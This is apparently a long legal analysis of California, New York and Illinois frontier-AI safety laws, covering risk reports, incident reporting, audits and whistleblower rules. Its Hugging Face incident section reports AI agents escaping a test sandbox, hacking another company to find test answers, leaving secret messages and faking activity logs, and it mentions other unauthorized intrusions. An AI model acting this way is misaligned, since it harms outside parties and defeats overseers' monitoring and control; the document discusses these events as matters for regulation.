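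Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which estimate how much danger its models pose. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic volunteered much of the new information, some of it alarming. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter.

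METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, at least four times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the risks of automated AI research. Both times METR expected Anthropic to update the public version, and published an original and an updated review with an appendix on the differences between them.

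The terms of access varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal copy of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The November review used far more non-public data. SB 53 requires none of these reviews, so a company that expected an unfavourable one could decline to arrange it.

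### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such statements about whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it still covers a safety claim that a developer honestly believes but has no reasonable basis for.

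The ban extends beyond frameworks and transparency reports, and on its face it would cover a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators. It probably does not punish a company for saying nothing, but a statement can mislead by leaving something out. For example, if a company announced that its model had passed every biological safety test but omitted that it had stopped the hardest test halfway, the announcement could be literally true and still misleading.

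METR's November findings about Anthropic are a useful test of the rule's reach, although they do not establish a breach. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

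METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An attorney general would first have to show that the sentence was about catastrophic risk or its management. The statute does not list the speed of research as a danger, and Anthropic could argue that the sentence was about productivity. But it appeared in a report on catastrophic risk, as part of an argument that the risk was low. The second ban, on misstating compliance with a framework, would be relevant only if the early-warning threshold was part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

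The sentence was probably not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it may have been misleading without the caveat, because readers of the public version could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was more confident than it was. METR's agreement that the risk was low suggests the difference was not material, but a warning threshold may have been crossed, and such thresholds are meant to prompt closer attention.

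The good-faith exception would probably protect the company on these facts. The company had given METR the version that contained its doubts, and it believed its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR adds that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. A company that published a confident figure while its private estimates clearly contradicted it would have a much weaker defence.

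The rule against misleading statements could also conflict with the right to redact. If a company removes a caveat because it contains a trade secret, the remaining text may mislead readers. SB 53 permits necessary redactions but does not expressly excuse a statement that becomes misleading because of one. The company's safest course is to state that the missing passage affects how certain its conclusion is.

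### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the act took effect. Nolan reports that the group claimed OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards required by the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the company's first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires the safeguards for models in that category, and they are intended to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

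OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

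The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

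The dispute depends on who decides what a company's framework means, which SB 53 does not settle. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI.

If OpenAI's reading turned out to be wrong, the good-faith exception could still protect its public claim that it had complied, because the exception applies to statements. It does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, which a company can violate even if it sincerely misreads what it promised.

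OpenAI's clarification also raises the question of whether the company had to amend its framework. If the note in the safety report materially changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. It had no need to do so if the note only explained what the framework already meant. Without this requirement, developers could revise their promises in the documents for individual models, where few readers would notice.

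### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two suits filed in November 2026 also challenge what developers do and claim about safety. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office announced a case against OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of deceptive safety claims.

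Three days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the platform as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed.

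The advocacy groups' suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs often use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53 reserves civil penalties to the attorney general but, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, does not expressly rule out private suits. Private groups might therefore try to enforce a company's published framework through the Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order instead of a penalty.

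## What developers must report to state governments

The frontier laws also require reports that the public does not see. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large frontier developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force during the incidents of 2026.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

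The California Legislature counts any of these events as a critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to the weights of a frontier model, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

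The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's act repeat all four of California's definitions, so an event that doesn't qualify in California won't qualify in the other two states either. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

The amount of harm required varies. For stolen weights and loss of control, one bodily injury is enough, even if minor. The catastrophe category is harder to interpret. For example, a frontier model might give expert help to a terrorist who releases a pathogen that kills three people but could have killed thousands. On a narrow reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On a broad reading, the risk materialized with the attack, and any resulting harm counts. The narrow reading fits the definition of catastrophic risk better, but California's instruction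 to interpret the act liberally favours the broad one.

None of the statutes defines "loss of control". A model that continues a task after its user has cancelled it would seem to qualify, but one that merely misinterprets an instruction probably would not. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and state officials may never learn of the incidents it decides not to report.

### What the injury conditions exclude

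Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model that can help people make biological weapons. The thieves can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. None of the three states requires a report of this theft unless it leads to a death or injury. If the death or injury happened a year later in another country, the developer might never learn that its model had contributed.

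Financial losses count only in the catastrophe category, which requires losses of more than $1 billion. If an agent escaped its user's control and destroyed hospital records worth $900 million without hurting any patients, the developer would not have to report it. The developer would have to report a physical injury caused by the same agent, such as breaking a warehouse worker's wrist with a robotic arm.

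Amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in California's Labor Code, still defines "critical safety incident" more widely. Its definition also includes unauthorized access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property, and all four categories cover foundation models in general. The chapter protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the wider definition may protect more employees, but it does not add to what the company must report. For example, a security engineer whose job is to prevent thefts of weights that would cost customers money could qualify for protection, even though the company would not have to report such a theft to the state. Illinois uses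 the narrower definition for both purposes.

### One report from discovery to filing

An example makes the deadlines easier to follow. Suppose a research company uses a frontier model to run its laboratory equipment. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the company tells the model's developer that a heater burned a technician. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the developer's engineers see in the logs that the model ignored repeated commands to turn the heater off. On Monday, March 8, an internal review concludes that the company lost control of the model and that this caused the injury.

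In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Monday's complaint was probably not enough, because a faulty heater could also explain the burn. The logs probably gave the developer enough information, so the report is due by 2 p.m. on Friday, March 5.

New York has the same trigger and adds a second, the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The statute joins the two with "or", and a court would probably count the 72 hours from whichever event comes first. A developer might argue that it has until 72 hours after its review ends on March 8, but that reading would let a company postpone its deadline by postponing its conclusion, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have little effect.

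California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define discovery. The report is due on March 17 if the developer discovered the incident when the engineers read the logs, or on March 23 if discovery requires a finished review. A slow investigation could therefore give a company more time in California than in the other two states. A developer that must report to all three will probably prepare one report within 72 hours and send California its copy early.

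All three states also have an emergency rule. Once a developer learns that an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. In the example, this would apply if the engineers realised on Tuesday that the same model was running heaters in other laboratories. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the emergency rule. This leaves some doubt about whether an emergency notice replaces the ordinary report, so filing both is safer.

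The 24-hour emergency rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which leaves a gap. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its stolen weights in an attack the following week, the theft would not qualify because nobody had yet been hurt, and the rule would not require the developer to warn anyone.

In California, developers file reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these reports. In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

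The reporting forms ask for little:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

No state expressly requires the developer to name the model, explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but doesn't have to. This matters most under the 72-hour deadlines, since a report written three days after an incident may be largely guesswork, and the agency could never receive the findings of the company's full investigation.

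| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
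| Recipient of the ordinary report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Later amendments | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Incidents with models below the computing threshold | Voluntary reports encouraged | No provision | Voluntary reports encouraged |
| First yearly public-sector report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

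Each state also has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's servers, which they reasoned might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

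The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It also reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

On the published facts, Snow was right about three of the four categories. The agents attacked another company's servers, and neither news report describes a theft of OpenAI's own weights. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct the catastrophe category covers, but nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, but neither report describes any physical injuries.

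The deception category more arguably applies because it requires no injury. SB 53 excludes deception of the developer only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, writing that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The company could answer that concealment is a normal part of hacking, so a test of hacking is also a test of concealment.

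What the agents were hiding, and from whom, would also matter. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, says the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to keep OpenAI from noticing or stopping them, their behavior looks like deception to subvert the developer's monitoring. If they did it only to fool the test's scoring, OpenAI could argue more strongly that they were not targeting its controls and monitoring.

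Even then, the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute doesn't define a baseline for the increase. The developer's own earlier risk assessments would be a sensible baseline. If OpenAI had assumed that its monitoring would catch agents behaving this way, and the monitoring failed, the incident would be evidence that the risk was higher than the company had thought. The case for a report would be weaker if OpenAI had already assumed that such agents could evade its monitoring.

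Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is therefore arguable, and Snow's statement does not settle it. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their findings in late August. Unless OpenAI had given Cal OES the same evidence privately, the agency reached its view without some of the facts most relevant to the deception category.

The deadline would also be open to dispute. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but a company can notice strange behaviour well before it understands what has happened. A court would have to decide when the company had "discovered" the incident. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have changed the main question, since all three states define the incident the same way.

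The authorities sought the details in other ways. OpenAI promised to share a technical report with relevant government bodies, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). An attorney general can use a subpoena to obtain far more than the four items on an incident form, but only after learning of the incident.

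### Intrusions that do not reach model weights

Hackers might also use AI agents to copy customer contracts and staff emails from a developer's office network without reaching its models. This would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident, because the weights category requires both access to model weights and a resulting injury.

The use of AI agents would not change this. If the agents did what their operators wanted, nobody lost control of them. The deception category covers a model that deceives its own developer, so it could apply only if the agents ran on one of the victim's models and subverted the victim's controls over that model. Breaking into an office database would not count as subverting those controls.

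Other laws may still require disclosure. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. That requirement protects the people whose information was exposed, and it can apply to an intrusion that has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and an unreleased model needs no transparency report. KQED reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

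SB 53 doesn't define internal use. Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025) suggests the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model. A more natural reading is the company's own use of the model, for example to write code or run experiments. The act's list of what a framework must cover supports this reading, because it describes a model getting around oversight as a risk of internal use.

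The summaries are due every three months, but in California a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. New York allows a different schedule only if its office agrees, and the Illinois act also contains wording that requires its agency's agreement. Even a quarterly schedule is slow for a developing problem, since a company that reports at the end of each quarter could assess a new danger in early July and not tell the state until late September.

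The duty also requires the company to summarise only the assessments it has made. However, its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and if the company commits in the framework to regular assessments, the attorney general can enforce that commitment.

### Secrecy and sharing between agencies

Journalists and researchers cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through a public-records request in California or Illinois. The California Legislature said that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is fair while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers reports about flaws developers fixed years ago.

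New York exempts incident reports too. In the Assembly's version of the March 2026 amendment, bill A. 9449, the exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to summaries under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably correct this, since the bill elsewhere calls for developers to submit the summaries confidentially.

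The agencies can pass incident reports to other parts of government. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Illinois has nearly the same list of recipients, and neither list clearly includes other states. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion, so it could send a summary to an Illinois official even though Illinois might be unable to send one to New York.

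Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the same channels. This could be valuable when a victim knows about an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But public reports are subject to the same definition of an incident, and outsiders will seldom know enough about a model to show that an incident meets it. The agencies must review developers' reports but don't have to review those from the public.

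### Filings so far and the yearly reports

No count of the reports developers have sent under SB 53 has become public, including on Cal OES's page for its portal. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The secrecy rules make this hard for outsiders to check. If developers have filed no incident reports, they may have had no qualifying incidents, or they may have failed to report them. The internal-use summaries would be better evidence of compliance, because developers must file them whether or not an incident occurs.

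The first official information should come from a report that Cal OES must produce every year starting January 1, 2027. The report will contain anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents the agency has reviewed, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) expects the report to give some information about AI's ability to attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not to identify which models pose the threat.

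Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few developers. If the report described a single incident that had already been in the news, readers could easily identify the company, so Cal OES might have to leave out most of the detail. A report of zero incidents would be safe to publish but would give little information about the risk, because the definitions exclude so much.

New York's yearly reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's are due by January 1, 2029. Both must also include any changes to the law that each state's agency recommends and other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The agencies could therefore discuss an event like the Hugging Face incident even if nobody had to report it. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar instruction.

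### Near misses and the volume of reports

Critics of the definitions argue that a state should hear about dangerous events before they injure anyone. Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint*, a law firm's summary of the California Report, lists tracking "real-world AI failures and near misses" among the report's recommendations. SB 53's findings say that reporting should help the government respond if models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". An agency that hears only about deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses will often learn of such capabilities too late.

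The incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument. Mission Local lists further cases in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, and one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. It says SB 53 did not cover those either. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The public knows about most of these events because companies chose to disclose them, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others there have been.

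A Cal OES spokesperson, however, told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. The Reason Foundation also considers it a strength that the law addresses demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Developers run huge numbers of tests in which models try to get around restrictions. A duty to report every attempt could make the few important cases hard to find, and Cal OES would need AI specialists to sort through the reports. Such a rule could also discourage companies from monitoring their models closely, since those that monitored most closely would have the most to report.

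This objection is much weaker against a narrow extension of the definitions. A legislature could require reports when somebody steals a frontier model's weights, or when a model breaks into another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Both events are serious and fairly easy to recognise. The cases that became public in 2026 would have produced a manageable number of reports, and a four-item form takes little time to complete. Sandbox escapes that harm no outsider are harder to classify because they range from trivial bugs to the first stage of the attack on Hugging Face. A short notice might suit those better, with a full report only if the agency asks for one.

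Others besides OpenAI want a stronger law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat how to sort that information as a choice the state still has to make. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the statute defines a critical safety incident, so only the legislature can change the definition.

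## Audits, whistleblowers, regulators and penalties

A state that relies on developers' own reports needs a way to detect false ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has since introduced a yearly audit, and New York is setting up a specialised office funded by developers.

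### The Illinois audit

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer must hire and pay its own auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have little to examine, because the act's framework duty also starts on January 1. The first useful reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before then.

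The act defines independence narrowly. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer may replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. It is also unclear whether an auditor that sells the developer consulting services has a "financial interest" in it. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The act does not require anyone to license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

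The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything it redacted before publishing. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and demand confidentiality. These precautions make leaks less likely but also make it harder to check a long set of test records against the developer's public claims.

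The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which covers transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and misleading statements as well as frameworks. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer hid a critical safety incident. The audit may still cover incidents indirectly, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as compliance with the act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster describes it more narrowly, as compliance with the framework requirements.

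The ban on misleading statements may be the most valuable part of the audit's scope, because an auditor can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, much as METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic agreed to that review voluntarily, but Illinois will require large developers to undergo one from 2028.

The auditor's report must contain:

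- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments
- the audit's method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and the people involved
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
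- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials receive the same redacted text as the public. They can request access to the audit report, but the act lets the developer make the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or attorney general from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand the full text in a lawsuit.

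The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But if the report describes a material departure from the framework, the attorney general already has much of the evidence needed to seek a penalty. This gives companies a reason to take the audit seriously, but also to look for a lenient auditor.

Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require independent audits, a condition California and New York do not have.

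### Compliance and adequacy

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework requires the company to test each model's hacking ability before release. The auditor asks for dated results and finds that the company tested one model two weeks after releasing it. This is a material deviation, which the auditor must describe in the report.

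Suppose the company ran every test on time and its newest model completed 75% of the tasks, below the 80% threshold. The company has complied, even if most outside experts think a model that completes 30% is already dangerous, and the auditor has no duty to question the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would let a company write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Illinois copied these requirements, so an auditor there might have to report that such a company had substantially complied.

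Vague frameworks are also hard to audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can meaningfully check this, because the company complies whether or not it seeks input. Audits could even make frameworks vaguer, since auditors can more easily catch a company breaking a precise promise. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" should counteract this if the state's office enforces it.

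### Support for the audit and opposition to it

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. According to the NYU Stern Center, the technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

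The NYU Stern Center considers this argument weak. It says that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to build the missing expertise. It also calls the audit modest, because checking compliance with a company's own framework does not require agreement on how to measure a model's danger.

The second reply is stronger, because an auditor can establish whether a test took place before a release without deciding what the test proves. But the opponents are right that the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" even though their field has none of its own. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

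Independent experts may also be hard to find. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in their Carnegie study of SB 53 that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The study's own contributors show how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

According to the NYU Stern Center, New York initially passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators "quietly stripped" it after months of talks with heavy industry influence. Governor Hochul's stated objection was that the bill as a whole imposed broad obligations without enough detail. That criticism could apply to an audit without agreed standards, but she may not have been referring to the audit in particular. The center's account of lobbying is plausible, though the center supports audits.

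### Whistleblowers in California

An employee may know that a statement is false long before an auditor or official does. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California gives employees two levels of protection. The state's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a suitable person within the company. Because SB 53 made frameworks binding, the general law also covers reports that a company has broken its own safety promises.

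SB 53 adds protection for employees who report dangers that break no law, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. A salesperson who overheard that a model was dangerous would almost certainly not qualify.

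To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but journalists are not among the listed recipients. The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure.

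The whistleblower rules partly fill a gap in the incident rules. A company does not have to report a theft of model weights until someone is hurt, but a covered employee who reasonably fears a catastrophic attack can tell the attorney general immediately.

The Institute for Law & AI fears that the high threshold for catastrophic risk will discourage reports, because an employee would have to judge whether a new and uncertain danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The whistleblower protection also excludes contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous abilities. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in late amendments, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

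#### Anonymous reporting inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report dangers or violations anonymously. Every month, it must update the employee who made a report on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every three months, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

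Anonymity may be hard to preserve when only a few people know about a problem, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person who reported it. An employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to qualify for the act's protection against retaliation. Someone who makes an honest but poorly supported report could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act.

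#### The burden of proof

Suppose a safety engineer tells the attorney general in March that her company skipped a test its framework required. In April the company fires her, citing poor performance. In court, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, though it need not have been the main reason.

The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Two mediocre performance reviews might make the company's explanation more likely than not, but they would probably not meet this much higher standard.

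SB 53 also lets a whistleblower seek a temporary court order, for example to get her job back, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule against retaliation. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. These rules matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at up to $10,000 per violation.

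The state's powers to act on a warning are less certain. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report, which should provide the first official evidence of how people use these rules. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the report is limited to anonymized, aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed.

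### Whistleblowers in Illinois and New York

Illinois repeats California's definition of a covered employee, its ban on retaliation and its anonymous channel. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. But it leaves out California's special burden of proof, temporary court orders and payment of lawyers' fees.

The whistleblower protection in Illinois's frontier AI law also lacks its own remedy. The law creates no private right to sue, and its main penalty clause does not list retaliation. An employee fired for speaking up would therefore have to rely on other laws, mainly the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the frontier law leaves in place.

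Illinois's confidentiality clause seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct this, since section 30 has nothing to do with such reports.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules and does not require developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but workers there can use the state's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI describes that law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if the harm would affect only one person. A contractor who tests models in New York could therefore have better protection against retaliation than one doing the same job in California.

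### New York's office and registration

The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services on January 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules against banks and insurers for almost a decade. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department may seek a similar leading role in AI.

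A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's business names, main address, New York offices and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%, so many public companies will have no owners to list.

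New York requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important details change. Illinois requires one every year and also asks private companies to name the people who owned at least 5% at any time in the past five years.

In both states, a company must identify itself and pay to register, but registration is not a licence, and the company does not have to show that its models are safe. The main purpose of registration is to let officials know which companies the law covers and whom to contact. This helps because those companies can be hard to identify from public information. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one large frontier developer that way, OpenAI.

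The registered companies each pay a share of the office's operating costs through pro rata fees. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, though the actual formula could depend on something else, such as revenue. Illinois funds its agency's work in the same way. This spares taxpayers the cost, but with so few companies paying, a large budget would mean high fees for each.

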